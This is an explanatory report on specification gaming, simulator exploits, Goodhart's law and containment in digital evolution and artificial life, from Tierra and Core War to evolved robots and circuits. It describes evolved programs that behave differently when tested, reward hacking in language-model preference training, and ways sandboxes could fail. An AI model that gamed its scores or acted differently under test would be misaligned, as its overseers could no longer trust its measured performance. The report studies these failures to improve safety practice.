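# Surprising behavior and safety practices in open-endedness and artificial life research

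## How digital evolution works and why it finds loopholes

Digital evolution is evolution that runs inside a computer. A program holds a population of candidates, such as robot designs or short pieces of code, and repeatedly copies some with small random changes while discarding others. Engineers use it to solve design problems, and biologists use it to study evolution in a simpler setting than nature. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces the idea back to the first digital computers and notes that Darwin's argument seems to apply to any system with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

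For decades, researchers have seen many evolved candidates earn top scores without doing what their designers wanted. For a long time these cases were mostly anecdotes to share at conferences, but they matter more now that researchers apply the same kind of search to AI itself. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such work has its own safety problems, and that nobody yet knows how far a creative search can be kept under control. Both the early cases and this concern stem from a mechanism simple enough to work through by hand.

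### One generation, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants a control program for a legged robot. Each candidate is a list of numbers that sets how the joints move, and the first thousand lists are random. A simulator runs every candidate and records how far the robot walks before it falls. That distance is the fitness function, the automatic score that determines which candidates leave offspring.

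The computer then picks parents. In a common method, tournament selection, it draws a few candidates at random and makes the best scorer among them a parent. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains that drawing more candidates makes selection stronger, because weak candidates have less chance of winning a larger tournament. After a thousand tournaments the computer has a thousand parents, with the best candidates appearing several times. It copies each parent's numbers and randomly changes a few in each copy, which is called mutation. Many systems also combine numbers from two parents, which is called recombination. The copies replace the old population, the simulator scores them, and the next generation begins. Some versions replace only a few individuals at a time, which *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) calls steady-state.

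The engineer's goals affect this loop only through the score. If the engineer wants a robot that walks but the score measures only distance, anything that increases the distance counts as progress. Assumptions left out of the score, such as that the robot should stay upright and use its legs, have no effect on which candidates breed.

### Selection without a score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the fitness function to a breeder who mates the fastest horses. Other digital systems have no explicit fitness function; their programs compete for memory or processor time, and those that get copied persist.

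Self-copying programs can emerge from random code. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The computer joins two programs end to end, runs the result, cuts it in half again and returns both halves to memory. The code can rewrite itself as it runs, so if one program happens to copy its own bytes over the other's, there are then two copies of it. Although no score rewards copying, stable self-copying programs appeared in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Thomas Ray's 1991 system Tierra also runs programs in a shared memory with no goal, but Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand.

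Many systems fall between selection by the experimenter and open competition among programs. Avida, a descendant of this line of work, gives extra running time to programs that complete small calculations. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) again started from random code but added a test. A program that correctly evaluates a polynomial is always eligible for an encounter with another program, unless the experimenters also penalize running time. A program that fails has a 30 percent chance of being eligible. Passing the test does not copy a program, so programs that can replicate soon overwrite one that solves the problem but cannot replicate.

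A system with no score cannot have a loophole in its score. Its author can still be wrong about what survival will favor.

These systems belong to overlapping fields. Evolutionary computation is the study of computing methods based on natural evolution, and most of its practitioners use these methods to solve problems. Artificial life is the study of life-like processes, especially evolution, in artificial systems. Some artificial life researchers work with chemicals instead of computers, and their work is not digital evolution.

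Open-ended search is any search, by evolution or another method, whose designers want it to keep producing new and useful things without a fixed final goal. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast it with directed search, the usual practice in machine learning, where a researcher writes the desired outcome as a formula and adjusts a system until it scores well. The walking robot came from directed search, even though evolution did the searching. Tierra is both artificial life and open-ended search. A machine-learning system that keeps inventing new learning algorithms could be open-ended without using evolution.

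### Why a program can surprise its author

The person who writes a digital evolution program does not know what it will do, even though the computer follows its instructions exactly. Even the random changes usually come from a formula, so a run with the same starting number gives exactly the same result.

Digital evolution is hard to predict partly because, as theoretical computer science has shown, the only way to learn what many programs will do is to run them. There are also too many possible programs to examine. Those in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues are only 32 bytes long, yet 32 bytes can take about 10^77 different forms. The experimenter writes the rules for searching those forms but never looks at more than a tiny fraction of them. Many results look obvious afterwards, so Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight. They define surprise as an outcome that differs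 significantly from what the experimenter expected.

Their collection of first-hand anecdotes includes three kinds of surprise that call for different responses. One is a loophole in the score, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking, and the remedy is a better score. For example, an evolved design for an optical system beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

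A simulator exploit depends instead on an error or shortcut in the simulated world. In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The scoring method was reasonable, but this error made an enormous force count as a very gentle landing.

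The remaining kind is a valid solution that nobody expected, so the experiment needs no repair. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of food, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers assumed that even the best would take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped at the end.

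A bad score cannot always be separated from a bad simulator. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon, the search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists' energy model was both the score and the simulated world, so the fault was in both. A very high score can also come from a valid surprise rather than a bug, and the two look the same on a chart, so somebody has to look at what the candidate does.

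### How a rare loophole takes over

A loophole that one candidate in a thousand stumbles on might seem harmless. Population genetics shows why it is not. Call a type's fitness the average number of offspring it leaves. (This is not the same as its score, which affects offspring only through the selection rule.) If one type has fitness w₁ and everything else has fitness w₂, each generation multiplies the odds of the first type by w₁/w₂. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* gives the rule for t generations:

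odds after t generations = starting odds × (w₁/w₂)^t

Suppose the type that exploits a loophole starts as 1 in 1,000 of the population, or odds of 1 to 999, and leaves twice as many offspring as the rest.

| Generation | Odds of the exploiting type | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 : 999 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 512 : 999 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 : 999 | 97.0% |

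Halfway through the generations it needs to become the majority, the exploiting type is still only 3 percent of the population, so a researcher who inspects a few candidates at random will probably miss it. A type with a smaller advantage also takes over, but more slowly. With 10 percent more offspring it becomes the majority after 73 generations, and with 1 percent more it takes 695. LibreTexts describes a similar takeover in a real population, where a drug-resistant virus in a macaque went from undetectable to making up all of the virus in about seven weeks of treatment.

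Tournament selection makes the ratio of 2 realistic. Suppose the computer draws two candidates for each tournament and the exploiting type beats every honest one. An honest candidate becomes a parent only when both draws are honest, so the honest share of the population is squared every generation. It falls from 99.9 percent to about 36 percent in ten generations. With seven candidates per tournament, the exploiting type holds about 91 percent after four generations. The margin of victory makes no difference, because only first place counts. The margin does matter under a rule that assigns offspring in proportion to score, so a bug worth a thousand times the honest score would win a majority in one generation.

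The formula ignores chance, and a single copy can die out before it spreads. If a candidate leaves two copies on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, its line goes extinct about one time in five. Mutation can also break the exploit during copying, and the ratio can change. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, points out that the strength of selection shifts when types affect one another's success, as they do in a tournament. These effects offer little protection in a long run, because mutation can produce the same loophole again. Weaker selection does slow the exploit's spread. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) measures selection by its "takeover time", the time the best type needs to fill the population under selection alone. A longer takeover time keeps other solutions in the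 population for longer.

Candidates often hit on loopholes because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, exploiting a flaw in the measure is often simpler than doing the job. A walking gait needs many numbers to be right together, while exploiting a flaw may take only one extreme value.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, although other scholars had described similar effects a few years earlier. In 1975 Goodhart observed that statistical regularities used in monetary policy tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

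Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the damage depends on what kind of error the measure contains. The score can be written as the goal plus an error. In the case they call benign, both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting for ever higher scores then keeps improving the goal, though by less than the score suggests. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, a very high scorer achieves about four-fifths of its score on the goal itself.

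When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from real quality. If the error is independent of the goal, pushing the score higher eventually stops helping. In an example where large errors tend to go with poor quality, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. Simulator bugs resemble heavy-tailed errors because almost no candidate triggers them, but one that does may score far above anything possible without the bug. A score can therefore work well for most of a run and fail badly at the end. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this pattern "extremal" Goodhart and notes that the problem may not show up under weak optimization.

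Selection pressure can also come from methods other than evolution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example from training language models on human preferences. A model gives two reasonable answers 49 percent of the time each and a bad one 2 percent of the time. The reward has a flaw that favors the bad answer, even though reward and quality still rise together across the model's ordinary output. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and then rescales, which is the same arithmetic as an evolutionary takeover. The bad answer becomes the majority once its factor exceeds 49 times the average of the other two.

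### Evolution has no intentions

When researchers say that evolution "cheats", "outsmarts" them or "plays dead", they are using shorthand. Evolution has no foresight, and nothing in the loop can want a high score or know that it is breaking a rule. Some candidates simply leave more copies than others. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same point about reward hacking in general, that the gap between score and goal is a property of the score and doesn't depend on what the optimizer intends.

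The shorthand is most tempting when evolved programs behave differently during a test. In one version of their experiment, Cicala and colleagues lowered a program's chance of an encounter for every step it used while taking the polynomial test. Programs evolved that could distinguish the test from a real encounter and took a shorter path through their code during the test. This doesn't suggest a plan, as it would in a person, because the programs were only 32 bytes long and the ones that wasted fewer steps got more chances to copy themselves.

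## Self-replicating programs and the first containment arguments, 1984 onward

Self-copying programs were used in a game and recognized as a security problem before biologists used them to study evolution. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, each player writes a short program, or warrior, in Redcode, a simple language. A simulator places the warriors in one shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and executes one instruction from each in turn. The last warrior still running wins. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tactics. Some warriors scatter instructions that crash any program that executes them, some scan the memory for an opponent before striking, and some copy themselves into many places.

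In November 1988, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm that ran on real computers, not inside a simulator as these battles do. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford writes in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) that the worm copied itself onto thousands of machines around the internet and clogged them. He distinguishes worms, which travel between machines as independent programs, from viruses, which insert themselves into other programs.

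A year after the worm, Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, set out to make self-copying programs evolve. The journalist Steven Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that Ray first planned to use ordinary machine code on an isolated personal computer labeled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, artificial life researchers at Los Alamos, suggested simulating an imaginary computer instead. The programs would use a language that worked only on that simulated computer, so a copy carried out of the laboratory would not run.

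### How Tierra works

Ray called the imaginary computer Tierra, Spanish for Earth. Its memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Each program has its own simulated processor and runs in short turns. A program can read and execute any code in the soup but can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it reserves for its offspring.

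Ray wrote only one program, the 80-instruction ancestor. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the copy its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps.

Ray built errors into the machine because evolution needs variation. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flips others at random throughout the soup. It also sometimes executes an instruction slightly wrong, such as adding two instead of one.

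When the soup is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as older ones die. An error generally moves a program up one place, while successfully executing either of two difficult instructions can move it down. Programs therefore tend to die as they age, and sooner if they make many errors.

In most machine languages, a jump instruction contains the exact numerical address of its target, and a random change to that address usually breaks the program. Ray instead used templates, short patterns made from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern, within a few hundred instructions in either direction. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to molecules that fit them without using an address to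 locate them. Templates also keep the language small. Tierra has 32 possible instructions, while Ray estimated that some versions of Redcode have about 10^11, counting the numbers inside the instructions.

### Parasites, immunity and cheating

Parasites were possible because a template search can continue past the edge of the program that started it. The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1100 and the end of its code with 1110, so flipping one bit turns the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation measures itself only as far as the false end marker and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

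The short program cannot reproduce alone, but if a complete program is nearby, the short program's search finds its neighbor's copying routine, and its own processor runs that routine to copy the short program. The host loses nothing directly, but it competes with a program that needs less processor time to reproduce. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail and the resulting errors move them up the reaper's queue, so the hosts recover.

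Ray named the programs that followed after their counterparts in ecology:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbor's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Copies itself; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the immune host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and diverts parasites' processors to copy it too |
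| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copies itself only beside a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Captures processors passing between social programs |

Getting around immunity was rare. Ray tested fifteen parasites of 51 instructions against an immune host, and only one could persist.

When a parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps it and loads it with the hyper-parasite's location and length. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drives parasites to extinction and leaves a population of closely related programs. Social programs can then evolve that save space by using a template in a neighbor's code to send their processor back to their own beginning. A cheater between two of them intercepts the processor on its way.

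Researchers at Los Alamos had warned Ray to expect years of work, but by Levy's account parasites appeared in the first run, in January 1990. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that he had no idea Tierra would produce all these types. The parasites were valid solutions under the rules, since Ray had deliberately left every program's code open to the others. He had not foreseen how programs would evolve to exploit that access.

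Evolution also made copying more efficient. Levy reports that Ray had guessed a program needed at least about sixty instructions to copy itself. In a later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes one that did it with 22, in 146 steps instead of 839. Another program, of 36 instructions, had evolved a way to double its share of processor time. This is closer to the loopholes found in engineering, because the program exploited the system's rules for sharing out time rather than a neighboring program.

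### Testing the containment argument

Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual machine was that evolving machine code could turn into viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Ray argued that on a real computer, Tierran programs are "nothing more than data" and no more dangerous than a text file. This is an early argument for what programmers now call a sandbox.

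There is a strong argument that Tierran programs would not spread by accident. A real processor cannot run one without the Tierra software to interpret it, so a stray copy on a computer without that software would do nothing.

Containment depends on the simulator having no serious faults. Ray's longest early runs executed 2.86 billion instructions, many of them in combinations no programmer would have written, and evolution is good at exposing errors in simulators. A bug that let a program write outside the soup could crash the real computer. Escape would be much harder, because the stray bytes would also have to work as real machine code and copy themselves, and nothing in the soup rewards the intermediate steps.

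Data is harmless only as long as no program runs it as instructions, which weakens the comparison with a text file. Spafford notes that some text and spreadsheet files contain commands that other programs execute, so a virus can spread through them. In 1999 the Melissa virus reached tens of thousands of computers inside word-processor documents sent by email.

People could also remove the barrier themselves by running evolved code directly on real hardware. Ray hoped to put useful code into Tierran programs, evolve it and translate it back into real machine code. He also suggested building Tierra's processor as a physical chip.

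Ray's second argument was that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve because almost any random change breaks it. In *Living Together*, Ray (1995) calls this likely but untested. In the same essay, he recommends confining all freely evolving artificial systems at least until people understand what they can do. He adds that confined programs might still do harm through the devices attached to their computer, so their owners should restrict those devices as well.

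### Tierra on other people's computers

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, asked volunteers to run Tierra in the background on thousands of connected machines, which would give its programs a much larger environment. On a single computer, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly could outcompete anything more complex. Spare processor time on the network would vary with the owners' habits, and programs might evolve to sense these differences and move between machines, perhaps staying on the night side of the planet. People could then look for useful programs, breed them, and remove their ability to reproduce before selling them.

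The evolving programs would now run on strangers' computers and send data over a public network. Ray's main safeguard was that the programs would have no direct access to the network. The Tierra software, which does not evolve, would carry all messages and exchange them only with other copies of Tierra. The *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that the programs could not reach the disk or any memory outside the soup. If a program specified an arbitrary network address to move to, the software would substitute the closest address of a participating machine. Ray also promised hard limits on each program's traffic.

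Ray compared Tierra to a mail program, which he said can carry messages from malicious people without causing trouble because the messages are only data. The Morris worm is a counterexample, since it spread partly through a flaw in Sendmail, a widely used mail program.

Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. At a workshop, Shimomura raised two risks. An outsider might fill the network with programs that did the outsider's own computing, such as code breaking. The speed measurements that Tierran programs used to compare machines might also reveal whether a volunteer was at the keyboard. The participants wanted the documentation to warn users about both. None of them thought it realistic that the programs would escape.

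Ray did run the network version. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) started it with a program that grows to ten parallel threads, two for reproduction and eight for sensing. Ray (1998) reports that the programs evolved many ways of choosing which machine to move to.

### Are computer viruses alive?

While Ray was building Tierra, other researchers were asking whether computer viruses were already a form of artificial life. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) argue in *Artificial Life* that they nearly are. They list eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description, metabolism and the ability to evolve. They argue that viruses have most of these properties and fall short mainly on evolution and stability, because random changes almost always break a virus. They treat life as a matter of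 degree and expect that somebody will eventually create a virus that can evolve far beyond its original form.

Spafford went through the same list, with growth added, and concluded that viruses are not alive. One objection to calling them alive is that the computer does the copying, so a virus reproduces itself no more than the blueprints for a photocopier do. Another is that viruses change because programmers rewrite them. The first objection is too broad, since it would also exclude Tierra's programs, and biological viruses depend on their host cells' machinery too. The second does distinguish viruses from Tierra's programs, and Ray made the same distinction when he wrote that Core War programs, viruses and worms can replicate "but fortunately, not" evolve.

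Spafford argues that researchers should not release viruses because they run without the consent of the computer's owner, nobody can recall them, and even those meant to be harmless cause damage through bugs and unexpected interactions. These objections apply whether or not viruses are alive. He compares experimenting with viruses to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax, and recommends either studying existing ones in known environments or building special environments, such as Core War, whose code cannot work outside them.

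Some researchers defended useful self-copying code. Fred Cohen, who formally defined the computer virus in 1983, wrote of "good viruses", a phrase Spafford considers a contradiction. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox had described worms that delivered mail and freed disk space on their laboratory's network. Harold Thimbleby proposed "liveware", which announces itself and asks permission before it runs. Spafford acknowledges that liveware might prove valuable. Asking permission addresses the objection about consent, but not the one about bugs.

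Farmer and Belin were more hopeful about artificial life. They thought it would probably arrive whether or not scientists studied it, and might become humanity's most beautiful creation. They also warned that self-reproducing weapons could become impossible to dismantle. They agreed with Spafford on containment. They described VENUS, a version of Core War in which programs mutate, and noted that its organisms could not escape into the computer's operating system. They wrote that "all responsible researchers" in the field took this precaution. The norm was very new, since Farmer had only recently helped persuade Ray not to use real machine code.

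### Self-copying without a designer

Ray started with a working self-copying program, which left open how such a program could arise. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes A. N. Pargellis's Amoeba, a 1996 system in which programs evolved from assembly-like instructions.

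In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw self-copying programs emerge from random code in several simple programming languages, even without random mutation. It is less clear how much this depended on programs rewriting one another, because short self-copiers may also be easy to find by chance. A later paper, *BFF* (2026), credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out how quickly they turn up by chance.

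Designers therefore cannot rely on leaving self-copying programs out of a system to contain it, because the system can produce them anyway. The 2024 programs still need a fixed interpreter to run, as Tierra's do, so Ray's argument also applies to them.

### Core War with a language model

Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, returned to Core War in 2026. Their method, Digital Red Queen, starts with one warrior, evolves a second to beat it, and then evolves each new warrior to do well against all its predecessors. Keeping the old opponents stops the search from cycling through warriors that each beat the last but lose to an earlier one.

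A language model writes the first candidates in each round and then makes the mutations. It receives a short Redcode manual, a warrior, and an instruction to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. The search keeps an archive of the best warrior of each behavioral type, defined by how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers. A weak but unusual warrior can therefore survive and lead to a better one.

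The researchers tested the evolved warriors against 294 warriors written by people. Warriors evolved in a single round against one opponent were specialists. Of the human-written warriors, 283 lost to or drew with at least one specialist, but any single specialist beat only about 28 percent of them. With more rounds, the warriors became better all-round fighters. Separate runs also converged on similar behavior, which the researchers compare to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

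Their safety reasoning resembles Ray's. Core War runs entirely inside a simulator, so they can study an arms race between programs before similar arms races develop among AI systems in the real world.

The language model weakens Ray's second argument, however. Ray expected brittleness to keep ordinary code from evolving, and Redcode is brittle in the same way. Earlier researchers evolved warriors by random mutation, but succeeded mostly in small memories. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and can propose changes that are much more likely to work than random mutations, in real programming languages as well as in Redcode. The simulator contains the warriors but does not stop people from applying the method elsewhere, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using it to discover real security exploits and defenses.

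## Evolved bodies, robots and circuits that exploited their worlds, 1994–2015

While Ray was running Tierra, other researchers began to evolve bodies that moved in simulated physics, and later circuits on real chips. Unlike Tierra, these experiments had explicit scores, usually for something easy to measure such as speed or height. Many of the accounts come from Lehman and colleagues, who collected them from the researchers involved, often years later.

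### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines, evolved virtual creatures made of rigid blocks connected by joints. A small network of calculations read each creature's sensors and set the force at every joint. Mutation could change both the body and the network. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to produce the next generation.

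To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. A taller body has more potential energy to turn into speed as it falls, and it lands farther away, so selection favored height. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them even farther.

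In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video of outtakes that show creatures cheating in unexpected ways. To keep creatures from gaining an advantage by falling from their starting position, Sims let each body settle before scoring began. The simulator switched off friction and the joint forces and ran until the creature's center of mass stopped sinking, which used up the energy of the starting position. Sims took the same precaution in a contest where two creatures competed for a cube, and also made taller creatures start farther away so that they could not win by falling on it.

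Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's design. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) lists four tasks: walking, swimming, jumping and following a light. The first jumping experiments scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, and occasionally a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its center of gravity was high from the start.

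Krčah then changed the score to measure how high the block that started closest to the ground rose, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks on top. Instead of jumping, it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot, which was the block being measured, swung up into the air.

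The new score still did not measure whether the whole creature had left the ground. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator checks at every moment which part is lowest, a creature gains very little by toppling, because its falling head soon becomes the lowest part.

### Free energy from simulated physics

Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, and the energy came from an error in the simulator.

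A simulator moves its world forward in small time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces keep their starting values throughout each step. This works well when bodies move slowly, but when a body part swings back and forth quickly, the method misses changes in the force on it during a step.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a weight on a spring. At each step, Euler's method multiplies the energy by

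1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the spring oscillates. If ωh is 0.01, ten steps add only 0.1 percent to the energy. If the spring oscillates fifty times faster, ωh is 0.5, and ten steps multiply the energy by about nine. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they gained from the same kind of error. The published version of the simulator estimates its own error and shortens the steps when necessary.

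Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a separate bug in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched each other in a certain way. After Sims fixed these bugs, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem when they evolved soft robots to move across the ground. The robots were made of small cells that could expand and contract like muscle. To save computing time, the simulator based its time step on the number of cells, with shorter steps for larger robots because they were assumed to be less stable. Robots with very few cells therefore got long steps, and the population evolved toward tiny bodies.

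Long steps helped because the simulator checked for contact with the ground only at the end of each one. A cell moving down at one meter per second can sink at most a millimeter into the ground during a step of one thousandth of a second, but up to two centimeters during a step of one fiftieth of a second. The simulator then pushed the cell back out with an upward force that was stronger the deeper the cell had sunk. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

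Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time step. The same system also produced robots that used opposing muscles to crawl like inchworms, a gait that did not depend on the error. Neural-network agents have since exploited physics engines in similar ways.

### The aircraft brake and the number that rolled over

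Robert Feldt's evolved aircraft brake controller depended on an arithmetic error. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), an evolved program sets the brake pressure for every ten meters of cable that an aircraft pulls out. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 meters per second. The program should stop each one near a target point, and always within 335 meters, without putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. The simulator adds a penalty for each failure, so a perfect score is zero.

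An enormous force can earn a perfect score if it exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Suppose, as an invented example, that the computer can store the force only as a whole number from 0 to 255 and, like a car's odometer, starts again from 0 after the maximum. The safe limit is 100, and the penalty is the amount by which the stored force exceeds it. A force of 256 would be stored as 0 and receive no penalty.

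| True force | Stored force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 255 | 255 | 155 |
| 256 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 44 | 0 |
| 400 | 144 | 44 |

Between 100 and 255, a larger force gets a worse score, so a search that made only tiny changes would move away from the bug. One large mutation can raise the force past 255 and get a perfect score, though some forces above 255, such as 400, still get a penalty. In this example the error affects only the safety check, so the simulated aircraft still stops.

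The early success made Feldt suspicious, because the problem should have taken many generations to solve. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt examined the simulator and found the overflow. The results published in 1998 look more like those of a hard problem. Feldt ran the system 80 times, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations each time. The best program still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609.

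Feldt warns that the software that evaluates the programs must be free of errors, because it judges every candidate and is therefore "a single point of failure". The episode also suggested that engineers could evolve inputs on purpose to find bugs in software, since evolved programs are good at exposing errors. Lehman and colleagues count Feldt's work among the important early contributions to what became search-based software engineering.

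### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

A more accurate simulator would have prevented the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used no simulator. He tested every candidate circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic cells that software can rewire.

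The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a high voltage for one and a low one for the other. A clock to time the tones would have made this easy, but Thompson provided only a corner of the chip with 100 cells and no outside components. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat.

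Thompson played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier experiments had failed with a score that checked only whether the output counted as high or low, which gave no credit for small improvements. With another version of the score, the search became stuck on circuits that copied their input to their output, because small measurement effects gave them slightly different readings for the two tones. Thompson added two correction factors so that such circuits would score zero.

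The run lasted two to three weeks and covered 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays changing voltages.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values one after another and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them constant. It worked much worse when he did this to one cell whose output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

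The circuit also depended on temperature. In Thompson's tests it worked perfectly across the whole 10-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output flickered for one of the two tones. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which makes it sound more fragile than it was.

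The best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent when it was moved to another part of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson therefore proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others.

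Thompson's evolved circuit exploited real physical effects, not a simulator bug. Logic cells consist of transistors, whose behavior varies continuously with voltage and temperature. Engineers can treat transistors as simple switches only by following design rules, such as making every part wait for a shared clock. Thompson imposed no such rules and scored only the output, so any physical effect that improved the output could spread through the population. The resulting circuit did what he had asked, but only under a limited range of conditions.

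### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Some of the circuits that evolved were not oscillators. Designers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

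Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that required oscillation gave evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The equipment sampled each output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

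The radio circuits exploited a loophole in the scoring, even though all the physics was real. Measuring for longer or requiring a stronger signal could have closed it. The successful oscillators produced at least 100 millivolts, while the radio circuits produced only about 10 to 50.

Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Some circuits evolved in earlier experiments had used the attached oscilloscope as part of their wiring and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

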